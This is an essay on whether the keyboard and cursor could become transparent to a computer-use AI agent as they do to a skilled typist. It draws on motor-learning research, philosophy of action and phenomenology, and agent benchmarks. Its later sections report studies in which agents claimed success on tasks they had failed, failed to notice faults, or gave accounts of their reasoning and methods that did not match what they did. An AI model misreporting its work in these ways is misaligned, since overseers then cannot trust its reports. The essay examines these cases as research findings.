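Most of this benefit may be due to which studies were published. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the same data with statistical models of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. The estimated benefit fell to 0.01 standard deviations for performance and 0.15 for retention. The data were nearly six times as likely if there was no average effect on performance as if there was one. For retention the ratio was only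 1.3, which is little evidence either way.

Researchers are still debating this. In *Beyond the pooled mean*, Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) analysed 200 effect sizes from this literature and found that the recommendation would hold even with more distortion than one standard correction for publication bias would remove. That correction is simpler than the models McKay and colleagues used, though. All the averages in the 2026 paper favour an external focus, but for every outcome, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall includes zero. A coach could have good reasons to follow the advice and still find that it does nothing for a particular athlete.

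Findings from individual papers are just as mixed. *The farther, the better* pools 11 comparisons and finds that attending to a distant effect beats attending to the body by 0.59 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 1.05. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* finds no significant difference between the two kinds of focus among athletes, but it draws on only four studies. *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers* finds that skilled skiers aged about 14 were no faster down a slalom course with one focus than with the other. In *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) repeated 25 studies in the field and fully replicated seven. One that failed to replicate had favoured an external focus in running, as FORRT's *Further Evidence for an External Focus of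 Attention in Running* records.

*An external focus of attention does not always benefit motor learning* reports an experiment with a cursor, which is closer to computer use than skiing is. People reached for targets in a virtual environment while the cursor moved at a 40-degree angle to their hand. One group of 30 attended to the cursor's path and another had an internal focus. Attending to the cursor's path did not give the expected advantage.

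Even a large benefit would have been only indirect evidence about tools, because researchers in this tradition count the tool as part of the effect. A golfer who attends to her club has an external focus, as McKay and colleagues define it, yet Beilock and Carr's experts putted worse when they attended to the club head. "External" therefore covers both the hammer and the nail, which Polanyi was trying to distinguish. The golf experiments are the better test of his claim, and they support a weaker version of it, which is that closely monitoring one part of a practised movement makes the movement worse, at least for people who aren't used to monitoring it.

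### Whether a keystroke is a decision

If the clerk thinks about words while her hands type the letters, it isn't obvious how many things she is deciding to do. Elizabeth Anscombe raises a similar question in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling the cistern and poisoning the people inside. Anscombe says these are four descriptions of one action. He is also contracting certain muscles and making the pump click in a rhythm, but he may not know about either.

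An action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Anscombe's test is to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and see whether he accepts the question. If a man working a pump is asked why he is clicking out a rhythm and replies that he wasn't aware he was, he wasn't doing it intentionally, even though he was pumping on purpose.

The clerk would accept the question "Why are you typing 'night'?" and answer that the word is in the draft. If asked why she pressed H, she would probably accept that question too, and say that she was typing "night". If asked why she moved her right index finger to the left, she may well reply that she hadn't noticed. So she presses H intentionally, as part of typing the word, without deciding on it separately, just as someone who walks to the door on purpose doesn't decide on each step.

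Corrections that typists don't report are a harder case. If typists who deny having corrected a word were unaware of pressing backspace, the keystroke was not intentional by Anscombe's test, even though it was the right one. Typing also complicates Anscombe's view that agents know their intentional actions without observing them. Typists seem to know without observation which word they mean to type, but often not which letters they have hit.

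Arthur Danto, in *Basic Actions* (1965), was looking for actions that we don't do by doing something else. I can lift my left arm with my right hand, but normally I just lift it. Danto calls an action basic if no other action of the agent's causes it. Typing "night" doesn't seem basic by this definition, because the clerk's finger movements cause the letters to appear. A definition based on intentions rather than causes is more useful here. It counts an action as basic for an agent if she doesn't do it by carrying out a further intention about how to do it. Typing the whole word can then be basic for the clerk even though it takes five keystrokes, just as catching a frisbee is for McDowell's catcher. Practice changes which actions are basic in this sense, as it did with Sudnow's chords.

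A typist's press of the H is a decision of its own only if it meets three conditions, and in ordinary typing it meets none of them. She must be considering whether to press the key. The question must still be open when she reaches the H, rather than already settled by her choice of the word. And her decision must be what moves her finger, because a thought that merely accompanies a habitual movement decides nothing. She meets all three conditions if she stops before the H because she suspects that the key is sticking, then presses it to find out.

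A person can name each step of an action without deciding on each one separately. People who give their telephone number say every digit aloud and could stop after any of them, but they decided only to give the number. Speed alone does not show how many decisions someone made either, since a slow typist may be typing a familiar word without deciding on each letter, and a fast one could in principle have made several decisions in advance.

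A beginner who hunts for keys comes much closer to deciding on each keystroke. She finds the N, presses it, and then looks for the I, with a separate intention for each key. If asked what she is doing, she will say she is looking for the I. She decides where to look and how to press, and she may have to choose a finger. But she doesn't decide that I comes after N, because she knows how to spell "night" and settled the order of the letters when she chose the word. She doesn't decide which muscles to use either, any more than the man at the pump does. After a few months she will type "the" without looking for any of its letters, but she will still have to hunt for the Q.

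## How a computer-use agent presses a key

The AI model inside a computer-use agent produces text, including commands for a separate program that developers call the harness. The harness carries out these commands, so the agent never touches a keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the company's developer guide, says the harness "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse". How much the model specifies about each keystroke therefore depends on which commands the harness accepts.

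### From the screen to the key

The harness first takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. Some agents work from a written description of the screen instead. In OSWorld, a widely used set of test tasks on desktop computers, the model can receive a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, according to *AgentHijack* (2026). An accessibility tree is the outline of buttons, fields and labels that programs provide for screen readers.

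The model may write out reasoning before it writes a command. In the format that Google uses for its Gemini 3 models, a click consists of the command's name, two coordinates and a short explanation called the "intent". The coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the screen. If the model writes 450 and 120 for a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the harness clicks 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. The harness then sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops issuing commands.

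Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a set of 17 commands dated August 2026. Three of them operate the keyboard: `type` enters a string of text, `key` presses one key or a combination such as Ctrl+S up to 100 times, and `hold_key` keeps a key down for up to 300 seconds. *EvoCUA* (2026) and *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) describe similar sets, with separate commands for pressing and releasing a key. An agent needs these to hold Shift while doing something else.

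The harness still has to turn these commands into keyboard input. OpenAI's sample code for a Linux desktop passes the text of a "type" command to xdotool, a utility that generates key and mouse events. For a "keypress" command, one version of the code presses the listed keys in order and then releases them in reverse.

### Entering a forty-character address

Suppose the ward clerk asks an agent to enter "flat 12, 8 orchard road, norwich nr1 4xx" in a form. The address has 40 characters, including spaces and commas, and no capitals, so a typist would press 40 keys. This would take her about six seconds at 155 milliseconds a key. On Logan and Crump's theory, she would choose about eight words and numbers, and her inner loop would handle the individual keys.

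The agent needs to issue a click on the address field and then a "type" command containing the address. If the cursor is already in the field, the agent needs only the "type" command. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this address probably takes 15 to 20 of them, depending on the model, plus more for the command's name and punctuation. Xdotool then produces 40 keypresses, or 80 events if presses and releases are counted separately. One of OpenAI's sample handlers sets the delay between keys to zero.

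So the model issues one keyboard command for 40 keys. It produces the tokens one after another, and any of them could have been different, but each token is a piece of the address rather than a key. "Norwich" takes seven keys but may be only one or two tokens. If the address had capitals, the harness would add the Shift key without an instruction from the model. Google's sample harness also selects whatever is in the field and presses Backspace before typing, which adds three keys that aren't in the model's command.

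An agent with a "type" command has little reason to enter text by using the "key" command for each character. An agent that did so would decide on every keystroke and issue 40 commands for this address. If it could send only one command at a time, it might also look at 40 screenshots. Agents do name single keys such as Return, or shortcuts such as Ctrl+S, but even then one command can cover several presses, such as four presses of Tab to move through a form.

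A model that writes code can be even less involved in individual key presses. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model operate the mouse and keyboard by writing short programs, which can contain loops and conditions. A program that copied 200 addresses of this length from a spreadsheet into a form would press 8,000 keys without the model having to write out any of them.

The typist also gets feedback from every key, as the experiments with stripped keyboards showed. The model gets none until the command has finished, and Anthropic advises developers that a short reply such as "OK" is enough then. If the click missed the address field, all 40 characters may have gone somewhere else, and the harness would still report success because it had carried out the model's commands. The next screenshot can show the mistake, but Anthropic says its models sometimes assume that an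 action worked without checking.

### Game players that name every key

A "type" command is of little use in a game, where holding a key can do something different from tapping it. *Game-TARS* (2025) proposes commands that each correspond to a physical input at a particular moment. In *GTAGym* (2026), the model gives each key a duration of up to one second, so it can hold W for a second to walk forward while pressing Space for a tenth of a second. The model may list each key only once per response, so typing our address, which contains seven spaces, would take at least seven responses.

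Speed matters too. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test based on League of Legends, the game keeps running while the model composes its commands, so an enemy may have moved by the time a click lands.

*Lumine* (2025) describes a game-playing agent from ByteDance that works at much closer to the speed of human hands. It receives five screenshots a second. For each one, the model writes how far to move the mouse, then six groups of key names, each covering 33 milliseconds. Each group contains zero to four names. A key stays down as long as its name appears in consecutive groups, and comes up when the next group omits it.

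In one example, the agent turns towards a treasure chest, runs to it and tries to open it. The first three groups contain Shift and W, the next two contain F and W, and the last contains only F. The model writes 11 key names, but the agent presses only three keys, because the other eight names hold down a key that is already pressed.

Lumine's format could in principle handle the address, although ByteDance did not build Lumine to fill in forms. It would take 40 groups with one key each, plus an empty group between the two x's so that the key could come up. The 41 groups would span seven screenshots, or about 1.4 seconds. Unlike the "type" command, this output would name every key.

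The same model can work either way. *GameWorld* (2026) shows one model playing a Mario game twice, once with low-level key and mouse commands and once with commands that name a meaningful action. Whether an agent names its keys is therefore partly its developers' choice.

### What "explicit" can mean

Saying that an agent presses its keys explicitly might mean that it issues each keypress as a symbol, that it writes out reasoning before it acts, or that it can report afterwards what it did. An agent can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

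Lumine writes out its key presses as symbols more thoroughly than any desktop agent that uses "type", yet it writes very little reasoning. Its training examples for reasoning contain one thought every 3.2 seconds on average. In that time it receives 16 screenshots and writes 96 groups of keys. The thoughts tend to come at turning points, such as when a plan has failed or a task is finished. Without reasoning, the first keys are ready after about 114 milliseconds. Reasoning raises this to about 234 milliseconds, longer than the 200 milliseconds between screenshots. ByteDance reports that these pauses are too rare to make the play look less smooth.

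A desktop agent may do the opposite and write a paragraph of reasoning before a "type" command that names no keys. It might work out which address to enter and in which field, but its reasoning is unlikely to cover the order of the letters in "norwich". An agent can therefore reason before every command without deciding on each keystroke separately. Lumine, conversely, can name a key without having considered it, much as people recite their telephone number without deciding on each digit.

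Agents differ just as much in what they can report. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a desktop agent from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab that sees at most 20 screenshots at a time. When it drops older ones, it keeps the text of its reasoning and commands, so it could look up exactly what it typed much earlier in a task. A typist has no such record and relies heavily on the screen. Lumine names every key it presses, but it keeps at most its last 20 screenshots and the keys that went with them, which cover four seconds of play. It clears even these when it writes a new thought.

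Even a complete record contains only the commands the model issued. If someone asked an agent running on Google's sample harness whether it had pressed Backspace, its commands would suggest that it hadn't, although the field would have received the keypress.

### Whether the reasoning explains the action

A record of commands doesn't explain why the agent issued them. The agent's written reasoning may not reliably explain this either, because of how developers teach models to write it.

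Qwen-CUA's training data includes recordings of people doing tasks on their computers. These people had not written down their reasons at every step, so a model supplied them afterwards. It saw the earlier steps, the current screen and the action the person had taken, and wrote a rationale for that action. A filter then discarded rationales that didn't fit the screen or the action, but it can't remove plausible rationales that are false. If someone clicked a button out of habit, or because it was the nearest, the training data may still contain a sensible argument for clicking it.

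Qwen-CUA's later training didn't correct for this. It rewarded the agent according to the final state of the computer, and adjusted the reasoning and the commands together. Reasoning that misdescribed what had led to a successful action would have received the same reward as an accurate description.

Lumine learned to reason from about 15,000 first-person thoughts that annotators, not the players, wrote. The annotators watched ten-second clips of recorded play, picked out the moments that looked like decisions, and wrote thoughts to explain them. The players may never have had these thoughts, so an agent trained on them learns what a reasonable onlooker would say about a move.

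In Google's printed example of a click, the coordinates come before the "intent", which explains the click. Models write from left to right, so if Gemini produces the parts of a command in that order, it chooses the coordinates before it writes the explanation. In that case, the explanation can't have guided the choice, though earlier reasoning might have.

None of this measures how often an agent's reasoning is wrong about its own actions, or shows that the reasoning has no effect. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude 4.6 models made fewer mistakes on computer tasks with a little reasoning than with none. But writing "the form requires a postcode" can make a model more likely to enter a postcode even if that thought wasn't why it chose the field. Similarly, the typists who accepted blame for errors the computer had inserted gave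 a reasonable account of what they could see, but were wrong about what their fingers had done.

The people supervising an agent may not see its reasoning. The models that support Anthropic's August 2026 commands leave it out of their output by default. Developers can ask for a summary, but the reasoning may not accurately explain the action, and a summary is one step further removed from it.

### How a routine could form

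A typist gets faster because every word she types is also practice. The model in a computer-use agent normally doesn't change while it works, so typing the hundredth address takes as much work as typing the first. Any routines it has must come from its training, the way it groups its commands, or something it has stored.

Lumine shows how training could produce a routine. Its model first trained on 1,731 hours of recorded human play, mostly screenshots paired with the keys and mouse movements that followed. The developers then added 200 hours of play with written instructions, and finally 15 hours with thoughts. Dreyfus's novices start with rules and later stop needing them, whereas Lumine could act before it had learned to reason about its play. After the first stage, it readily picked things up and fought nearby enemies, but it had trouble breaking off to go somewhere else. Instructions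 helped it switch. The early behavior is at least similar to a habit, and the effect of the instructions is at least similar to the way deliberate thought can redirect one.

Training might also shorten the reasoning that an agent writes before familiar actions. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2 on a version of OSWorld while writing about 3,600 tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0 with about the same number of tokens and 83.3 with 21,800. An agent can evidently do well with little reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training shortened Qwen-CUA's reasoning.

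Anthropic's models can adjust how much they reason at each step, within an effort level the developer sets. The company describes most computer-use actions as "perceptual and mechanical", and thinks reasoning helps most with planning several steps ahead, recovering from unexpected screens, checking the screen against the instructions, and difficult projects in professional software. In its tests of the Claude 4.6 models, medium effort came close to the highest success rate with about half the tokens of high effort. Low effort used fewer tokens than no reasoning, because the model made fewer mistakes and had less to redo.

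Anthropic suggests turning reasoning off for short, predictable tasks where speed matters most. With the newer Claude Opus 4.7, however, the maximum reasoning setting gave the best results, so the right amount of reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. An agent must already have learned a task well enough to manage without reasoning, because turning the reasoning off doesn't give it a habit.

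An agent can also act with fewer interruptions by sending commands in batches, such as clicking a field, typing an address and asking for a screenshot in a single response. On a set of long tasks, Qwen-CUA took 218.9 turns on average, compared with 105.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.5 for GPT-5.5. Much of that gap may be because Qwen-CUA could issue only one action per turn, while the other two could issue several. Typists would recognise the risk of batching. If the first action misses, the rest go ahead on a false assumption, and Anthropic advises against batches when an agent is exploring or recovering from an error.

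A stored procedure is the closest these agents come to learning on the job. Developers can put examples of successful commands in the model's instructions, as Anthropic suggests for repeated tasks. A model that writes code can go further, because OpenAI's recommended set-up can keep what the model has defined from one call to the next. The model could write a procedure once for entering an address, then run it with a single line containing each new address. The program would then contain the routine, and the model would only have to decide when to use it.

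That decision can itself be difficult. The developers of Qwen-CUA gave it and an older model, Qwen3.7, access to a command line, where a short instruction can replace a long series of clicks and keystrokes. Both models finished in about 23% fewer turns, but Qwen-CUA's score fell from 58.7 to 55.1 and the older model's from 51.6 to 41.8. The developers attributed the drops to the models switching to the command line unnecessarily or at the wrong moment.

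## Whether such an agent's keyboard could become transparent to it

After years of practice, a ward clerk no longer has to think about the keys. Her computer-use agent issues an explicit command whenever it types an address, and the command may look the same on its first day as on its thousandth. People who agree about everything in the agent's log can still give four different answers to whether the keyboard could become transparent to it. One is that such explicit commands rule transparency out. Another is that the right kind of routine is enough, whatever the commands look like. A third is that the question only makes sense for a being with experiences. The fourth is that the agent was never aware of its keys, so they cannot withdraw from its awareness.

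### Named keys and exact coordinates

Merleau-Ponty held that a typist intentionally moves her fingers without picking out any key as an object at a certain position. An agent clicks on a field by writing down its coordinates, and may name the keys it presses when playing a game. If Merleau-Ponty is right about skill, the keyboard and cursor can't be transparent to such an agent, because it operates them as an onlooker would describe them.

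This objection is only partly true of agents. A "type" command contains letters, not keys, so an agent doesn't pick out keys in ordinary typing. The objection fits clicking better. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, point out that today's models write click coordinates as ordinary text, whereas two years earlier they needed labels drawn over the screen or a separate model to find the target. But agents measure these coordinates from the edges of the screenshot, their view of the computer. If someone drags the window containing the agent's desktop across a larger monitor, every button moves within the office but its coordinates for the agent stay the same, just as the clerk can type as before after pushing her keyboard to one side.

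The coordinates leave out the hand's current position, which matters to a typist because her finger has to reach N from wherever it was last. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) reports that one model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, almost always failed when it had to move a cursor a certain distance from its current position, and suggests that this was because its training had relied so heavily on absolute coordinates. If so, that model's relation to its cursor was quite unlike a typist's relation to her fingers, but different training could change it.

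There is also a problem with inferring so much from the form of a command. A motion-capture system could record the end point of every movement the clerk's fingers make without showing that she had aimed at coordinates. Merleau-Ponty's claim is about how the movement arises. A defender of the objection could reply that an agent's coordinates are symbols, which it can read back and reason about. But someone who signs her name also produces symbols she can read back, without working out each letter.

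### Dreyfus on rules and networks

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus made the best-known case against AI built on explicit representations, in which programs relied on facts and rules that people had written down. He argued that no such list could capture everyday skill, because a program would need further rules to determine which facts mattered in a given situation, and still more rules to apply those. He thought such programs resembled novices, such as a driver who shifts gear at ten miles an hour because an instructor told her to.

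Dreyfus also criticized programs inspired by Heidegger. In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, which played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracked things by their role, such as the block it was about to kick, rather than by their coordinates. This is fairly close to encountering them as equipment. Dreyfus (2007) objected in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the programmers had fixed these roles and the responses to them in advance, so Pengi had no skill and learned nothing.

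Dreyfus was more favourable to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother, contrasts them with the older tradition of symbol manipulation. He liked that a network's past can change its responses without it having to store or retrieve particular memories. He thought this explained experts better than rules did, but not novices.

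The model inside a computer-use agent is a neural network. It produces symbols, but nobody wrote rules that link a picture of a form to the right place to click, so Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules doesn't apply to it directly.

Dreyfus later objected that everything is similar to everything else in some respect, and a network has to find the same things similar that people do. He thought that human bodies help people do this because they affect what we encounter early and often, and what counts as success. He concluded that networks would not acquire our skills until they had bodies structured like ours. By 2007 he thought they would also need something like our needs, pleasures and pains.

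This now looks too strong, at least for office work, because models without such bodies operate ordinary software well. Dreyfus could reply that they learned a human sense of what is similar from text and recordings made by people with bodies. That seems right, but it explains how an agent without a body could acquire a skill rather than showing that it can't. Dreyfus also conceded that a disembodied being could master chess on an imagined board if it could perceive the position and act to change it, and filling in a form is more like this than like playing tennis.

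### When routine takes over the interface

Naeem's test is whether a person has to attend to a tool in order to use it, and the test is easy to adapt to agents. An inexperienced agent has to work out both how to operate the interface and what to enter, while an experienced one only has to work out what to enter.

Some agents usually stop looking up how to use a tool once they have experience with it. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models operate a calendar, a task list and a mail program through commands rather than a keyboard. When only the documentation gave the fields that a command required, agents new to the task always consulted it before acting, but at most 6% of agents that had already completed a similar task did so. One of these experienced agents wrote that it could search again but already knew the format.

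Written reasoning can also get shorter as a task becomes routine. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models play simple video games whose rules they had to discover. In a single illustrative run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote at length when an attempt began or something new happened, and briefly while it carried out a familiar plan. After winning a level once, people typically needed 32 steps to win it again, and the models between 45 and 88. Some of the models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their reasoning.

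An agent that writes less about its interface may not be doing less work on it. A model does a lot of computation for every token it writes, and some of that computation may concern the format of a command even if the text never discusses it. A typist's inner loop also works on the keys the whole time she types. Practice lets her leave that work to the inner loop, so the functional answer needs a similar division within the agent, between whatever sets the task and whatever operates the interface.

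The harness provides one such division, since it turns a single "type" command into 40 keypresses. But developers wrote the harness, and the agent didn't acquire it by practice. Someone who hires a driver no longer has to handle the steering wheel, but this doesn't make the wheel transparent to her. A procedure the agent wrote itself, or a routine that training built into the model, would be a better candidate.

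### Whether anyone is there to be aware

On Wheeler's account, a skilled user loses awareness of the tool as an independent object. Only something with awareness can lose it, so a keyboard would be neither transparent nor obtrusive to an agent that experiences nothing.

Heidegger's analysis sets an even stricter condition, because every chain of purposes ends in a way for somebody to live. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." It is not clear that the clerk's agent does anything for its own sake. It does work within her purposes, and an apprentice who cares nothing about shoes can still use an awl with skill, but the apprentice at least cares about something else, such as getting home.

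People disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, computational functionalists hold that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether anyone can judge that a particular AI is conscious. If transparency requires a subject of experience, then we don't know whether an agent's keyboard could become transparent to it.

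Those who favour the functional answer can accept all of this and say they mean something else by "transparent", which makes the disagreement partly about the word. But the phenomenologists were describing what it is like to use a tool, and an agent could reproduce the whole organisation of skilled typing without experiencing its typing at all.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses "transparency" in another sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a conscious representation transparent if the system that has it can't recognise it as a representation. When the clerk looks at her keyboard, she seems to see the keys themselves, not a model of them constructed by her brain. Someone who realises that she is dreaming recognises the scene as a product of her own mind, and Metzinger calls such representations opaque.

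Either kind of transparency can occur without the other. When somebody swaps the N and V keys, the keyboard stops being transparent to the clerk as a tool, but her perception stays transparent in Metzinger's sense because she still takes herself to be looking at real keys. If she types fluently in a dream that she knows is a dream, the keyboard is transparent to her as a tool, but her experience isn't transparent in Metzinger's sense. So a model's inability to inspect its own internal states doesn't make its keyboard transparent to it. It doesn't make those states transparent in Metzinger's sense either, unless they are conscious, because he applies the term only to conscious states.

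### Commands and motor nerves

When the clerk lifts a finger, signals travel along nerves to the muscles of her forearm. She has never noticed these nerves while typing, and it would be odd to say that they had withdrawn. William James argued in 1890 that people don't feel the outgoing signals, only the resulting movements. If an agent's effectors are like motor nerves, its keyboard can't become transparent, because it was never an object for the agent.

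Heidegger's account requires that we can notice a tool, but not that we noticed it before it withdrew. Most people can't remember a time before they could work a door latch, but they notice the latch if it jams. If a nerve in the clerk's arm fails, though, she notices a weak or numb hand, and probably learns about the nerve from a doctor.

By this standard, commands are not much like nerves. The model receives a description of each command along with the task, and an error message may name the command that failed. The agent can also weigh one command against another and decide, for example, to paste an address instead of typing it.

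The keypresses that the harness generates are a closer match, since they don't appear in the model's input. But they can fail in visible ways. *cua-speedrun* (2026) lists faults in the software that passes agents' commands to a computer. In one, a request to type "<" produced ">". In another, the software silently dropped a Caps Lock press, so the text came out in lower case. An agent that saw the wrong character and traced it to the key mapping would have discovered its keyboard much as the clerk discovers hers. The best counterpart to a motor nerve is probably the computation inside the model that produces the command, since the model can't observe it through screenshots or error messages.

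### What a model can say about its own methods

Researchers can look for each of the four marks of transparency separately, without settling whether the agent has experiences. Routine seems to produce something like task focus, in which the agent keeps track of the task but stops checking the interface. In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, the interface changed after the agent had gained experience with it. The agents' first attempts still had the right content, such as the right people to invite, in at least 95% of runs, even though many put it in a field that no longer existed.

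AI models also contain an operation that engineers call "attention", which controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. This is a poor measure of task focus, because a model could draw heavily on a command's description without attending to it in the phenomenologists' sense, just as a typist relies on the feel of the keys without attending to them.

Limited report is the easiest mark of transparency to find. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates roughly how large the sum is, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

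Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. Claude isn't the only model to use an unusual method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, in effect turning one number by the amount of the other, as one might add hours on a clock.

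Typists who can't place a letter on a blank keyboard often leave the space empty, but Claude confidently and completely described a procedure it hadn't used.

This is good evidence that a model can do something well and misdescribe how it does it. It is much weaker evidence about keyboards, because addition isn't a tool, and models probably have little access to how they choose any output, practised or not. With people, we can at least compare a skilled typist with a beginner. To learn about agents from their limited ability to report how they act, researchers would have to show that a model's accounts of how it operates an interface get worse as its skill with that interface improves.

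Unlike a typist, an agent can also usually recite the standard keyboard layout, because its language model was trained on many descriptions of it. This doesn't count against transparency, just as it doesn't for a typing teacher who can recite the layout.

### Learning how a cursor responds

Incorporation is harder to apply, because an agent has no arm for a tool to extend. Its closest equivalent to a body schema would be a working sense of how its commands change what it sees.

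Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, tested for this by hiding how a mouse movement would affect the screen. Agents had to drag an object into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the object followed the cursor exactly. In the altered version, the point of control stayed at the centre of the screen while the view moved around it, and the object's movement was scaled up or down by a factor that varied between episodes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every ordinary episode but in only 2% of the altered ones. Telling it that the view was egocentric and that it should explore first raised its successes on 50 of the altered episodes from one to 11.

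A much smaller model did far better after training. Lu and colleagues first trained it on 24,000 demonstrations of six such tasks, which brought it to 41.3% on the altered dragging task. Further training by trial and error raised this to 92%. The model received a new screenshot after every movement, so it could adjust each command to how the object had just responded. If the object moves two pixels for each pixel commanded, the right command is half the remaining distance. The correlation between the model's commands, adjusted for distance, and this ideal correction rose from 0.61 to 0.80 with the trial-and-error training.

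The comparison is hardly fair to GPT-6 Astra, since the small model had practised these tasks. But the result suggests that a network can learn to adjust to an unfamiliar "hand" within a few movements. This is a weaker result than that of the grabber experiment, which found that people reached differently even after they had put the grabber down.

De Vignemont and colleagues also call the body schema "coercive", and training can give agents habits that are at least as hard to break. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the commands in 16 test environments without changing their effects. In a simulated shop, an agent trained on examples that used "click" kept writing "click" after the command had become "press", although the environment kept listing the valid commands. Models without this training almost never used the old names. One trained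 model's score in the shop fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the commands were replaced with synonyms, though other trained models lost only a few points. The agent's habit is coercive, but it is tied to the wording of commands, whereas a typist whose key has been moved at least starts reaching for the new place.

### Modelling the effects of one's own actions

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One of them, embodiment, is close to incorporation. It requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use this model in perception or control. It doesn't require a physical body, and Butlin, Long and colleagues thought an agent living entirely in a simulated world might be a better candidate than a model that controlled a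 real robot. The revised account, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses such indicators to adjust estimates of how likely a system is to be conscious, not as proof.

Lu and colleagues' trained model may meet this indicator, because its movements shift its whole view and it appears to allow for the size of the shift. But it might just be reacting to each error in turn, without a model of what its commands do.

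An agent could meet the indicator without the cursor becoming transparent to it. It could write out that it had moved 100 pixels, that the object had moved 50, and that it should therefore double its next command. It would be controlling the cursor with a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, but it would still be reasoning explicitly about the cursor. A beginner at the keyboard is in much the same position, since she knows what each key will do to the screen but still has to think about the keys. Meeting the indicator is also compatible with transparency, since a skilled mouse user presumably has such a model too and seldom thinks about the mouse.

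Enactive critics, who hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going, think that even a rich loop between action and perception isn't enough. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that a robot with such a loop still has only the goals its designers gave it, and that nothing matters to the robot because its existence doesn't depend on what it does. On this view, a computer-use agent can't have equipment, since it has no stake in whether the form gets filled in.

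This may be a good reason to deny that the agent has concerns, but it doesn't fully explain transparency, because the clerk's life was just as much at stake on the day she first hunted for the N key. Being alive might be a precondition for transparent tools, but her keyboard must have become transparent through practice.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactive theorist himself, showed in 2000 how much of that practice a machine can imitate. He simulated a robot that steered towards a light, and whose connections changed whenever the activity of its simulated neurons left a certain range. When he swapped its left and right sensors, a change it had never encountered during its development, it first steered away from the light but eventually recovered. The simulated robot wasn't alive, but it had a stable way of operating, which it restored after the swap disrupted it. Most computer-use agents lack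 even this, because the models inside them don't change as they work.

### Interfaces that change without warning

The clerk notices a swapped key because "vight" appears on her screen. Agents respond very differently depending on whether they get any sign of the fault.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of tasks that six models carried out with software tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault, so some apparent detections were probably responses to other difficulties. Models that reasoned before acting noticed fewer faults than their counterparts but changed their plans more often.

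*AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded with normal inputs and failed with altered ones. In 27 of them, the model's output included no remark that anything might be wrong.

Experience with a tool can make an agent worse at using it after the tool changes. Xu and colleagues renamed the "attendees" field of a calendar command to "guests". The calendar still accepted "attendees" without an error but ignored the names entered there. The description given to the agent listed the new field. Across changes of this kind, experienced agents succeeded only 49% of the time, far less often than agents new to the task. One noticed that a field had gone from the description and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In tests with complete documentation, experienced agents failed 348 times and reported success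 in all but one of those cases.

These agents don't seem absorbed in the task the way a carpenter is, because she notices when the nail doesn't go in, and they mostly didn't check what the program had stored after using an outdated command. When they did check, they corrected it in 94 of 97 runs. A breakdown evidently needs feedback from the work as well as a fault in the tool, and the clerk gets that feedback from her screen without asking for it.

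*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to remapped keys. It gave 28 commands meaningless names, let models discover what each one did, and reassigned seven of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every set of five tasks either way, but reassigning the names raised its average number of actions from 116 to 194. It also called commands by outdated names 2.3 times per task. A model that had already identified every command could have found a missing one with at most six extra calls, by following each displaced command back to its previous name. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently used this method.

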